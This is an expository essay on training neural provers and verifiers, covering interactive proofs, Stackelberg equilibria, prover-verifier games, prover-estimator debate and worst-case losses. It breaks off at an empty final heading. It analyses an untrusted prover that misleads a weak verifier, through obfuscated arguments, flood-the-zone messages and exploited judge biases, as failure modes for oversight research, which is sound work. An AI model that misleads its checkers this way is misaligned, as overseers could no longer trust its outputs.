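# Stackelberg equilibria and worst-case loss in training neural provers and verifiers

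## Background: proofs, games with a leader, and two ways to count errors

A neural interactive proof trains a weak neural network that people trust, the verifier, to judge claims by questioning a stronger network that they do not trust, the prover. Researchers study this arrangement because the most capable AI systems increasingly produce work that people cannot easily check, and a small model that could check it reliably with the large model's help would be very useful.

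*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses programming as its running example. A large model can write a program for every task it receives, but nobody can follow how the model works. A small model that could not have solved the task itself has to decide whether the program meets its specification. Part of the specification is in ordinary language, so standard formal verification tools do not apply. The small model can ask the large model questions, such as what a certain loop does when the list is empty. But the large model's training may reward it for getting programs accepted whether or not they work, in which case some of its answers will mislead. In this example, the input is a specification and a program, the claim is that the program meets the specification, and the small model is the verifier, which ends the conversation by accepting or rejecting.

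### Interactive proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) formalised an idealised version of this situation in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. They defined an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between two machines, a prover and a verifier, that share an input. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and it may flip coins that the prover does not see. If the claim is true, the verifier must accept with high probability when the intended prover helps it. If the claim is false, the verifier must accept with only a tiny probability, whatever the prover does. This protection against false claims relies on the verifier's coins being random and requires no knowledge of the prover.

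An example from the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course in computational complexity, shows how a weak verifier can catch a powerful prover making a false claim. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The prover claims that two given graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, sends the prover the shuffled copy and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the copy contains no information about the verifier's choice, so any prover, however powerful, is right exactly half the time.

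The protocol works only because the verifier's coin is secret. A prover that knew the verifier's choice could get any pair of graphs accepted. A verifier that used no randomness would gain nothing by asking questions, because the prover could predict them all and put its answers into a single written proof.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the claims an efficient verifier can check by interaction are exactly those that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. These include every claim with a short written proof and, most complexity theorists believe, many others. This theorem is the main reason to think interaction is useful. It shows that such verifiers exist, but does not guarantee that a neural network will find one by training.

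### Completeness, soundness and what a total below 1 buys

The completeness error is the highest probability, over true claims, that the verifier rejects when the intended prover helps it. The soundness error is the highest probability, over false claims and all possible provers, that the verifier accepts. In the graph example, these errors are 0 and 1/2. Goldwasser and her co-authors required both to become negligible as inputs grow. Hammond and Adam-Day count a prover and verifier as a valid proof system whenever the two errors sum to less than 1, which is a much weaker requirement.

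The right threshold for the sum of the completeness and soundness errors is 1, though it looks very lenient. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts everything with probability *q* has a completeness error of 1 − *q* and a soundness error of *q*, which sum to 1 whatever *q* is. If the sum is below 1, every true claim has a better chance of acceptance than any false claim has under any prover. Repetition can then widen this gap.

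A verifier with completeness error 0.1 and soundness error 0.6 is nearly useless on its own, because a skilled prover can get it to accept a false claim six times in ten. But if the whole protocol runs 100 times on the same claim, with fresh randomness each time, a true claim gets at least 90 acceptances on average and a false one at most 60. The verifier should accept the claim if at least 75 runs accept, which is halfway between the two averages. A simple majority vote would fail because 60 acceptances is already a majority.

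Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, bounds how often this goes wrong. In *m* trials, the share of successes differs from its mean by *t* or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2*t*²*m*). With *t* = 0.15 and *m* = 100, that is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. Each error is therefore at most about 0.011, and the total falls from 0.7 to at most about 0.02.

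The smaller the gap between the two averages, the more runs are needed. If the two errors had summed to 0.99, the threshold would be only 0.005 from each average, and the same reliability would take 90,000 runs. For this reason, Hammond and Adam-Day add a technical condition for errors that vary with the length of the input, which is that the gap may shrink no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in that length.

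Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the trials are independent, but a cheating prover that faces all 100 runs at once can choose its answers in one run by looking at the others. Goldreich (2025) shows in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* that if the soundness error of one run is *b*, the probability that any particular *k* runs all accept a false claim is at most *b* to the power *k*, however the prover links its behaviour across runs. A generalised form of the inequality needs only this fact to give the same bound.

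The argument works only if the figure of 0.6 holds for each false claim separately. If it were an average instead, the verifier could always accept six false claims out of ten and always reject the other four. Running the protocol 100 times on one of the six would then produce 100 acceptances, and the average error would still be 0.6.

### Losses, equilibria and commitment

To train networks towards a proof system, we need to express that goal as a loss for each network to minimise, and game theory gives us a way to do this. In a game, each player has a set of strategies and a loss function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. Each player tries to minimise its own loss. A neural network's strategy is a setting of its weights. A prover-verifier game, introduced by Anil and colleagues in 2021, is a game between a prover and a verifier whose equilibria are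 intended to be proof systems.

"Equilibrium" has more than one meaning, and the difference matters here. A best response is a strategy that minimises a player's own loss given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best response, so no player can reduce its loss by changing only its own strategy.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other (the follower) will see it and play a best response. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm able to commit to a production quantity gains an advantage over its rival.

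Mehta, in *Stackelberg Eq. & Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small game in which commitment changes the outcome. With its payoffs rewritten as losses, it looks like this (the row player's loss comes first in each cell):

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the players choose at the same time, the row player should choose Up, because its loss is 1 lower with Up than with Down in either column. The column player can work this out and chooses Left. Up and Left form the only Nash equilibrium, in which the row player loses 2.

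If the row player commits first and chooses Up, the column player chooses Left as before. If the row player commits to Down, the column player does better with Right, and the row player loses only 1. So the row player should commit to Down, even though Down is the worse move against any fixed column.

This works only if the row player cannot go back on its commitment. Once the column player has settled on Right, the row player would like to switch back to Up and lose nothing, but a column player that expected the switch would not have chosen Right. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) therefore assumes that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the leader's commitment before moving.

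The leader can do better still by committing to a probability. Suppose it plays Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. The follower then expects to lose 0.51 from Left and 0.49 from Right, so it picks Right, and the leader's expected loss is 0.51. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and if it picked Left the leader would lose 2.5. Under Hammond and Adam-Day's definition, the leader minimises its loss assuming that the follower breaks such ties in the way that is worst for the leader. This game then has no exactly optimal commitment, because playing Down with probability 0.501 is better than 0.51, 0.5001 is better than 0.501, and so on. It does have approximately optimal commitments, which come within any chosen tolerance of the best achievable loss.

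A Stackelberg equilibrium is verifier-leading when the verifier commits to its strategy first. Hammond and Adam-Day's central theorem relates valid proof systems to approximate equilibria of this type, in a game whose losses count errors on the worst input.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

For a single input, the natural loss is the probability that the verifier's decision differs from the correct answer. There are two obvious ways to combine the losses on many inputs into one number. The expected loss is their average over the input distribution, and the worst-case loss is the largest of them. On a finite data set, these are the average and the maximum over the examples.

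This example uses a data set of five programs, three correct and two with bugs, and two verifiers with the following invented error probabilities. Each verifier gets help from the intended prover on the correct programs and faces the most misleading prover on the buggy ones.

| Program | Verifier A | Verifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
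| 4 (buggy) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 5 (buggy) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Expected loss** (all five equally likely) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| **Worst-case loss** | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Verifier A has the lower expected loss, so ordinary machine learning would select it. But if these five programs were the only inputs, A would not be part of a valid proof system, because its completeness error of 0.05 and soundness error of 1.00 sum to more than 1. Verifier B's errors are 0.30 and 0.40, so it accepts correct programs at least 70% of the time and buggy ones at most 40% of the time. Running B 100 times with an acceptance threshold of 55 would reduce its error on every program to about 0.011 or less. Repetition would not help A, because it would accept program 5, which is buggy, in all 100 runs.

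In the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of what it means to trust a model. One can test that a model is right on 99% of typical inputs, but a user with a particular input and answer cannot tell from that result whether the answer is correct. Hammond and Adam-Day say that expected loss is by far the more common objective in machine learning today, but that for safety-critical systems one would ideally minimise the worst case.

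A maximum over a data set also has a weakness, since it misses any worse example that nobody collected. If there is a sixth program that fools verifier B every time, the table does not show it.

### Gradient descent with two players

Networks do not compute equilibria directly. They learn by gradient descent: calculate the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With two networks the simplest procedure is for each to do this on its own loss at the same time. Write *v* for the verifier's weights, *p* for the prover's, *L*ᵛ and *L*ᵖ for their losses and *α* for the step size. One round of simultaneous gradient descent is

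*v* ← *v* − *α* ∇ᵥ*L*ᵛ(*v*, *p*)

*p* ← *p* − *α* ∇ₚ*L*ᵖ(*v*, *p*)

The subscript on each gradient shows which player's weights vary. The verifier computes its gradient with *p* fixed, as though the prover would not change, and the prover does the same with *v*.

In the 2-by-2 game above, let *d* be the probability that the row player plays Down and *r* the probability that the column player plays Right. The row player's expected loss is *d* + 2(1 − *r*), and the column player's is *d*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *d*). The row player's expected loss therefore has slope 1 in *d* everywhere, while the column player's has slope 1 − 2*d* in *r*.

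The players start at *d* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. The row player moves to *d* = 0.5, and the column player, whose slope is −0.2, moves to *r* = 0.52. This first step lowers the row player's loss from 1.6 to 1.46. But the row player's slope never changes, so *d* keeps falling. Once *d* is below one half, the column player's slope turns positive and *r* falls too. Both probabilities end at 0, which is Up and Left, where the row player loses 2. That is more than its starting loss, and almost four times the 0.51 it could have had by committing to *d* = 0.51.

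## Why the verifier has to commit first

Commitment matters at least as much between a prover and a verifier as in the 2-by-2 game. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes every order in which the two could commit. In the paper's game, the prover sees the input and sends one message, and the verifier cannot ask questions. The verifier reads the message and as much of the input as it can process, then gives a probability that the claim is true.

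Write *P*ᵥ(*y* | *x*, *m*) for the probability that the verifier gives to answer *y* when the input is *x* and the message is *m*, where answer 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". If *y* is the correct answer, the losses are

*L*ᵛ = E[−log *P*ᵥ(*y* | *x*, *m*)]

*L*ᵖ = E[−log *P*ᵥ(1 | *x*, *m*)]

where E is the average over inputs and messages. With logarithms to base 2, a player loses nothing when the verifier is certain of the answer that player wants, 1 bit when the verifier gives that answer a probability of one half, and infinitely many bits when the verifier rules it out.

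The verifier is trained to give the correct answer, while the prover is trained to get a "yes" from the verifier whether or not the claim is true. These objectives agree when the claim is true, so the prover is rewarded for sending the best evidence it can find. When the claim is false, they conflict, and the prover is rewarded for sending whatever misleads the verifier most.

Anil and colleagues want this game to produce a verifier that makes no errors. Some prover should be able to convince it of every true claim, and no prover should be able to convince it of a false one. Such a verifier and the prover that convinces it of every true claim form an error-free proof system. This is stricter than a valid proof system, which may make some errors.

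### The eight orders of play

In the game, the prover chooses a strategy, the verifier chooses a strategy, and the players learn the problem instance, meaning an input and its correct answer. These events can happen in eight orders, because the prover and verifier can choose one after the other or at the same time. A player that chooses before seeing the instance needs one rule that works for all inputs. If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, the relevant outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise it is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by whichever of them chooses first.

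Anil and colleagues reached these verdicts:

| Order | Is every equilibrium error-free? | Is every error-free proof system an equilibrium? | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, then instance | No | Yes | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flooding the zone |
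| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The most obvious failure is a trivial verifier. If the verifier's weights can depend on whether the given program has a bug, then for a buggy program they can be weights that reject everything. The loss is then 0 without any proof, but the same weights would also reject every correct program.

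This argument justifies the first "no" in the last four rows, but not the second. An error-free proof system also gives the verifier a loss of 0 on the known instance, and the prover cannot gain by changing its message, so the system seems to be an equilibrium under these orders too. These orders are still not useful for training, because they also have many worthless equilibria.

### A prover that leads sends nothing useful

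Anil and colleagues use a very small game to show what happens when the prover commits first. There are two inputs, 0 and 1, which are equally likely, and the correct answer is the same as the input. The prover can send message 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier sees only the message. The prover has two strategies:

- The informative prover sends 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 1.
- The uninformative prover always sends 2.

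The verifier can accept only on message 1, reject everything, accept everything, or mix these three rules with any probabilities.

Suppose the prover commits to being informative. The verifier's best response is to accept only on message 1, which always gives the right answer. On input 0, the verifier then assigns "yes" a probability of 0, so the prover's loss is infinite on that input and therefore on average.

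If the prover commits to always sending 2, the message gives the verifier no information. The verifier's best response is to mix "reject everything" and "accept everything" equally, which gives each answer a probability of one half. The prover then loses 1 bit on each input. This is better than an infinite loss, so a prover that commits first does this, and the error-free pair is not an equilibrium under this order.

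Giving the verifier partial information also increases the prover's loss. Suppose the prover's messages left the verifier 90% sure of a "yes" half the time and 10% sure the other half, and that these probabilities were accurate. The prover would lose 0.15 bits in the first case and 3.32 in the second, or about 1.74 on average. Under a logarithmic loss, a fall in the verifier's confidence adds more loss than an equal rise removes, so the prover does best when that confidence never changes. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

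The result depends partly on the logarithm. If the prover's loss were the probability of rejection, and the verifier still minimised its own log-loss, the prover would lose one half on average with either strategy. It would then be indifferent between hiding information and providing it.

### A verifier that ignores every message

When both players choose their strategies at the same time, before the instance appears, the error-free pair is a Nash equilibrium. So is the pair in which the prover always sends 2 and the verifier always assigns probability 1/2 to each answer, because neither player can reduce its loss by changing strategy alone. The verifier cannot get its loss below 1 bit if the prover always sends 2, and the prover loses 1 bit whatever it sends if the verifier ignores its messages.

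The verifier would be better off in the error-free equilibrium, but it cannot reach it by changing only its own strategy. If it starts accepting only on message 1 while the prover is still sending 2, it will reject input 1 with certainty and its loss will be infinite. The prover also gains nothing by switching first, because the verifier ignores its messages.

This changes if the verifier can commit first to accepting a claim only when it receives message 1. The prover then has an incentive to send message 1 whenever the rules allow it, which is on input 1.

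### Why verifier-leading equilibria are error-free

The proof is simplest when the verifier commits first, the instance appears next, and the prover chooses last. It assumes only that an error-free proof system with a deterministic verifier exists and is among the strategies available to the players.

1. The prover knows the verifier's rule and the input, so it sends the message with the highest probability of acceptance. Call this probability *a*.
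2. The verifier's loss is then −log *a* on a true claim and −log(1 − *a*) on a false one. Neither can be negative.
3. The loss on a true claim is 0 only if some message is certain to be accepted. The loss on a false claim is 0 only if every message is certain to be rejected. The verifier's average loss is therefore 0 exactly when it makes no errors on any input that can occur.
4. By assumption, some verifier achieves a loss of 0. A verifier with a higher loss could do better by committing to that one instead, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium. A verifier with a loss of 0 cannot improve, so it can.

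The verifier-leading equilibria are therefore exactly the error-free proof systems.

Anil and colleagues prove the same result for the order of play in which the prover chooses before the instance appears, but their proof overlooks ties. An error-free verifier gives every false claim a probability of 0, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does. Every strategy is then a best response, including sending useless messages on true claims. If the prover breaks ties in the way worst for the verifier, as in the definition Hammond and Adam-Day use, an error-free verifier can have an infinite loss. If it breaks them in the verifier's favour, some unsound verifiers can have a loss of 0, because an indifferent prover need not exploit their mistakes.

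This is a minor problem in practice, because a network with a softmax output never assigns a probability of exactly 0. In the three-message game, suppose the verifier commits to always accepting message 1 and accepting any other message with probability 0.01. The prover then loses 3.32 bits on average if it is informative and 6.64 if it is not, so it chooses to be informative. The verifier loses about 0.007 bits.

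The assumption of a deterministic, error-free verifier is much more restrictive. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that, for efficient verifiers, it limits the result to claims with short written proofs (the class NP). It excludes the graph protocol, which uses a secret coin and has a soundness error of 1/2. The proof also relies heavily on this assumption, because an average loss of 0 forces the loss on every input to be 0. If the best achievable average is above 0, a verifier can reach it by doing badly on a few inputs and well on the rest.

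The later paper *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a related theorem for a game with both a helpful and a misleading prover, in which the verifier also leads.

### Every such equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium

In an error-free proof system, the verifier's loss is as low as it can be. The prover gets every true claim accepted and cannot get any false claim accepted, so it cannot gain by changing its strategy either. Every verifier-leading equilibrium in this game is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

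This is not true of Stackelberg equilibria in general. The row player in the 2-by-2 game would gain by going back on its commitment, but an error-free verifier would not. The verifier's commitment matters because it rules out the other Nash equilibria, such as the one where the verifier ignores every message.

Anil and colleagues relied on this result when they trained networks. They looked for Nash equilibria, which take less computation to find, and then tested whether the trained verifier withstood a stronger prover.

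### Prover-estimator debate

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) seem to recommend the opposite order, since they want training to converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first. Their protocol is a form of debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question that the human judge could not answer alone.

The protocol addresses a weakness in earlier debates, where one system splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge. A dishonest debater can split a false claim so that neither side can tell which subclaim is false. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A debater that claims the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each range contains none. Its opponent can tell that the argument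 is wrong but cannot identify a range that contains a factor.

In the new protocol, the opponent is an estimator, which gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of choosing one. In this example, it could give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the estimate turns out to be wrong in that direction, the prover earns a reward and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover does not know where the factor is either, it has little chance of finding a bad estimate.

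*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains why the prover has to commit first in its protocol. An honest prover does well against any estimator, so it can commit without knowing which one it will face. But the paper's method for constructing a good estimator against a dishonest prover uses that prover's strategy, so the strategy has to be fixed first.

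This is compatible with the results of Anil and colleagues, because neither the prover nor the estimator has the verifier's role. The protocol fixes the scoring rule and the use of human judgement before either of them chooses a strategy, so in effect the verifier commits first, the prover second and the estimator last. The prover also has no reason to produce an overwhelming volume of material, because a capable estimator can hold the prover's expected payoff to a level that rises with the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

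For honesty to be the equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need assumptions about the prover, the argument and the estimator:

- **The prover knows the answers.** One of its available strategies must correctly answer the original question and every subquestion that the debate could reach.
- **The argument is stable.** If each subclaim has at most a probability *δ* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρδ* of being wrong, for some moderate number *ρ*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has *ρ* = 4. An argument with 20 steps that all have to hold has *ρ* = 20.
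- **The estimator has enough computing power.** It must be able to consult the prover's strategy many times. The bound on its size grows by a factor of more than 8 with each extra subclaim per round, so "somewhat more compute than the prover" is only a fair description when there are very few subclaims.

Let *d* be the number of levels of subclaims. If the first two assumptions each hold on all but a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, then in every approximate prover-leading equilibrium the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly. Of the 5*ε*, 2*ε* is for questions where an assumption fails, *ε* is for imperfections in the estimator, and 2*ε* is there because the equilibrium is only approximate.

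These conditions are demanding. With *ε* = 0.01, *ρ* = 4 and two levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees 95% correct answers only if each of the two assumptions fails on at most 1 question in 6,400. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on questions too hard to check.

The stability assumption has been the main point of dispute. Without it, a dishonest prover still cannot do well on average, but an honest prover may lose with a correct argument. Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, objected in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. She did not think the result should much change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem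 for such methods. Three of the researchers who wrote the 2026 paper later found and corrected an error in the original main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The new definition allows long chains of reasoning, but the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks as *ρ* grows.

Irving added in the same comments that the estimator needs the same knowledge as the prover, and that the argument fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model. The protocol therefore lets a weak judge supervise two strong systems, but it does not work when a weak estimator is paired with a strong prover.

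The guarantee is also an average over a distribution of questions. A prover that meets the 95% bound could give the same wrong answers to the remaining 5% of questions every time.

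## Why errors have to be counted on the worst input

The equivalence Anil and colleagues proved depends on a verifier that makes no errors, and some later theorems kept that assumption. The 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* pits a helpful and a sneaky prover against one verifier, and its proof relies on the verifier's loss reaching 0 at equilibrium. The proof in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* also relies on the verifier's options including a perfect classifier.

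Real language models make errors of both kinds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model challenges the answers of another, notes that a model judging claims near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments or miss flawed ones. The paper therefore does not claim formal completeness or soundness, and evaluates only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

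### Zero soundness error leaves only short written proofs

If an efficient verifier has soundness error 0, it never accepts a false claim, whatever its coin flips and whatever the prover sends. For a true claim that it sometimes accepts, one accepting conversation and the verifier's coin flips form a record that anyone can replay in polynomial time to confirm that the verifier accepts. No such record exists for a false claim, so the record is a short proof and the problem is in NP.

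This doesn't work for the graph protocol. A record of that protocol might show that the verifier secretly picked graph 1 and that the prover answered "graph 1". Two isomorphic graphs produce the same kind of record whenever the prover guesses right, so the record doesn't prove that the graphs are not isomorphic. The protocol is convincing because a prover with a false claim would probably fail at least once in many runs, but a written record cannot show that the verifier's choices were random.

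A deterministic verifier is also limited to problems in NP, because its soundness error can only be 0 or 1, and an error of 1 is too high for a valid system.

Removing the completeness error carries no such penalty. Furer, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that every problem with an interactive proof has one in which the verifier always accepts true claims. Interaction can go beyond written proofs only if the verifier sometimes errs on false claims, so a useful theory has to allow those errors.

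### A valid system that is not an equilibrium

Hammond and Adam-Day asked what happens if the verifier may make errors while the losses stay the average log-losses of Anil and colleagues. They state in Proposition 7 that the equivalence between valid proof systems and verifier-leading equilibria then fails in both directions, and they use one small game to argue for both.

The inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the claim is that the input is odd. The prover has three strategies, which send these messages:

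| Strategy | Input 0 (false) | Input 1 (true) | Input 2 (false) | Input 3 (true) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Parity** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Fold** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Copy** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the paper, the formula for Parity disagrees with the table row for it. The row above follows the formula, which is the only version that fits the paper's losses.

The verifier mixes three rules. "Middle" accepts messages 1 and 2, "Low" accepts messages 0 and 1, and "All" accepts every message. Inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability *a*, and input 3 has probability 1 − 3*a*.

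Suppose the verifier plays Middle with probability 5/8 and Low with probability 3/8. It then always accepts message 1, never accepts message 3, and accepts message 0 with probability 3/8 and message 2 with probability 5/8. If the prover plays Parity, the verifier always accepts both true claims. None of the three strategies sends message 1 on an even input, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 5/8. The error is 0 on true claims and 5/8 on false ones, and this prover and verifier form a valid proof system.

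It is not an equilibrium, because the prover can lower its average loss by switching from Parity to Fold. Parity sends 0 on both false claims, so its average loss is *a*·log(8/3) + *a*·log(8/3) = *a*·log(64/9), or about 2.83*a* bits. Fold differs only on input 2, where its message has a 5/8 chance of acceptance, so Fold's average loss is *a*·log(8/3) + *a*·log(8/5) = *a*·log(64/15), or about 2.09*a* bits.

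This failure is fairly harmless. If the prover switches to Fold, the errors stay at 0 and 5/8, because the soundness error was already measured against the most misleading prover. The new pair is not an equilibrium either, since the verifier could reduce its loss from 2.09*a* to 2*a* bits by mixing Middle and Low equally. Any theorem that equates validity with equilibrium needs some tolerance, whichever losses it uses, because validity only requires a total error below 1 and an exact equilibrium requires the best verifier available.

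### Does the equilibrium in this game fail to be valid?

The other half of the proposition matters more, because it implies that training could reach an equilibrium and still produce a worthless verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day state that the game has a unique verifier-leading equilibrium, in which the prover plays Copy and the verifier plays Middle and Low with probability *b* = 3*a*/2 each and otherwise plays All. They put the total error at 2 − 3*b*, which is at least 1 whenever *a* is 2/9 or less. They reason that a small *a* makes input 3 very common, and that the verifier has to play All often to get this input right.

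But Copy is not a best response to that verifier. Fold sends the same messages as Copy except on input 3, where it sends 1, and all three rules accept message 1. With *a* = 0.1, the verifier accepts input 3 with probability 0.7 if the prover plays Copy and with certainty if it plays Fold, so the prover would switch to Fold.

A prover that plays Parity or Fold gets both true claims accepted with certainty, so the verifier loses only on the false ones, where playing All never helps. On input 0 the prover has to send 0, which only Middle rejects. On input 2 it can send 0 or 2, and it chooses whichever the verifier accepts more often. The verifier's true optimum is therefore to play Middle and Low with probability 1/2 each. Its error is then 0 on true claims and 1/2 on false ones, so the system is valid.

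So the game as printed does not support the second half of the proposition, but simpler examples show that the danger it describes is real.

### How averages reward neglect of rare claims

Suppose that 99% of inputs are true claims and the remaining 1% is a single false claim. The verifier can commit to being strict or lax, with these errors when the prover plays its best:

| | Strict | Lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
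| Probability of rejecting a true claim | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability of accepting the false claim | 0 | 1 |
| **Average error** | 0.0495 | 0.01 |
| **Total worst-case error** | 0.05 | 1 |

If the verifier leads and minimises average error, it commits to accepting every claim, so its verdicts give no information. The strict verifier is close to perfect, and its average error is higher only because the false claim is rare.

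Improving the strict verifier makes the problem less likely but doesn't remove it. If it ran its check twice and accepted when either run did, it would reject only 0.25% of true claims, and its average error would fall to about 0.0025. The lax verifier would still have a lower average error if the false claim had a probability of 0.001.

The log-losses used by Anil and colleagues give some protection here, because a verifier that is certain of a wrong answer has an infinite loss. With these losses, the best commitment in this example is to be strict 20% of the time and lax otherwise. The verifier then rejects true claims 1% of the time and accepts the false one 80% of the time. These error rates add up to 0.81, which is poor but valid.

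In other cases the logarithm is not enough. Suppose that common claims make up 98% of inputs, and that one rare true claim and one rare false claim make up 1% each. A careful verifier is wrong 40% of the time on every claim, so its total error is 0.8. A hasty verifier is always right on the common claims and always wrong on the rare ones. Assume the same prover strategy is best against both. The mixture of the two verifiers with the lowest average log-loss is 95% hasty. It loses 0.13 bits on average, compared with 0.74 for the careful verifier. But it is wrong 97% of the time on each rare claim, so its total error is 1.94. The mixture is an equilibrium of a game with average log-losses, but it isn't valid, even though a valid verifier was available.

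Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make a similar point about using language models as judges. These judges agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour some answers because of their position, length or authorship. A prover could exploit such a bias on every claim where it helps. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the probability of accepting each false claim separately, for every strategy the prover might use.

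One of the paper's examples is an organiser who reviews a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements to meet and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/20, whatever argument the model produces and however rare bad schedules are. After 59 such checks, the chance of accepting any particular bad schedule is below 5%. The extra checks also make it more likely that a good schedule is rejected. An organiser who wrongly fails 1 check in 100 would reject a good schedule about 45% of the time. Both errors are well above 0, but they add up to about 0.5, so this is a valid system.

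### The repaired losses

Hammond and Adam-Day change two things about the earlier game. The prover and verifier now take turns sending messages, so the verifier can ask questions. And the losses count the worst true claim and the worst false claim:

*L*ᵖ = (worst error on true claims) − (worst error on false claims)

*L*ᵛ = (worst error on true claims) + (worst error on false claims)

The verifier errs when it rejects a true claim or accepts a false one, so both players have the same aims as before.

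The loss has to count the two maxima separately. Repetition can make a verifier with errors of 0.1 and 0.6 reliable, but if the loss were the largest error on any claim, this verifier would have a loss of 0.6, worse than a coin flip's 0.5. Adding the two errors gives the verifier a loss of 0.7 and the coin flip a loss of 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 8 of Hammond and Adam-Day states that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form a valid system if and only if they are an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of this game. The idea is easiest to see in a version where the prover plays an exact best response and only the verifier has a tolerance.

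For a verifier *v*, let *C*(*v*) be the lowest completeness error any prover can achieve with it, and let *S*(*v*) be its soundness error, which already accounts for every prover. Assume some prover attains each of these values.

1. A prover can use a different strategy on each input. On every true claim it can send the messages most likely to get that claim accepted, and on every false claim it can send the most misleading ones. It therefore reaches *C*(*v*) and *S*(*v*) at the same time. No prover can have a loss below *C*(*v*) − *S*(*v*), so every best response has exactly these two errors.
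2. Against a best response, the verifier's loss is then *C*(*v*) + *S*(*v*).
3. Let *T* be the lowest value of this sum that any verifier can achieve. A valid system exists, so *T* is below 1. Set the verifier's tolerance to 1 − *T*, and call its commitment approximately optimal if its loss is less than 1 − *T* above the minimum.
4. Suppose that *v* belongs to a valid system. The completeness error of the intended prover is at least *C*(*v*), and its sum with *S*(*v*) is below 1. So *C*(*v*) + *S*(*v*) is below 1 too, which is less than 1 − *T* above *T*. The commitment is approximately optimal.
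5. Suppose instead that the commitment to *v* is approximately optimal. Its loss is then below *T* + (1 − *T*) = 1, so *C*(*v*) + *S*(*v*) is below 1. Together with a prover that best responds to it, *v* forms a valid system.

Step 1 fails if the prover cannot combine strategies. For example, a prover might have only two settings, mild and pushy. With the mild setting, the verifier's worst errors are 0.3 on true claims and 0.3 on false claims, so the prover's loss is 0. With the pushy setting, the worst errors are 0.95 and 0.9, so the prover's loss is 0.05. The prover therefore chooses the mild setting, and the verifier's loss is 0.6. But the soundness error is the worst case over all provers, including the pushy one, so the total error is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. If the prover could be mild on true claims and pushy on false ones, it would choose to do so, because its loss would be −0.6. The verifier's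 loss would then rise to 1.2 and match the total error.

A neural prover has a single set of weights, so it can combine strategies in this way only if it can tell true claims from false ones and has the capacity to treat them differently. The first condition holds because the definition of the game requires a prover that could solve the problem itself, but nothing guarantees the second.

### How much work the tolerances do

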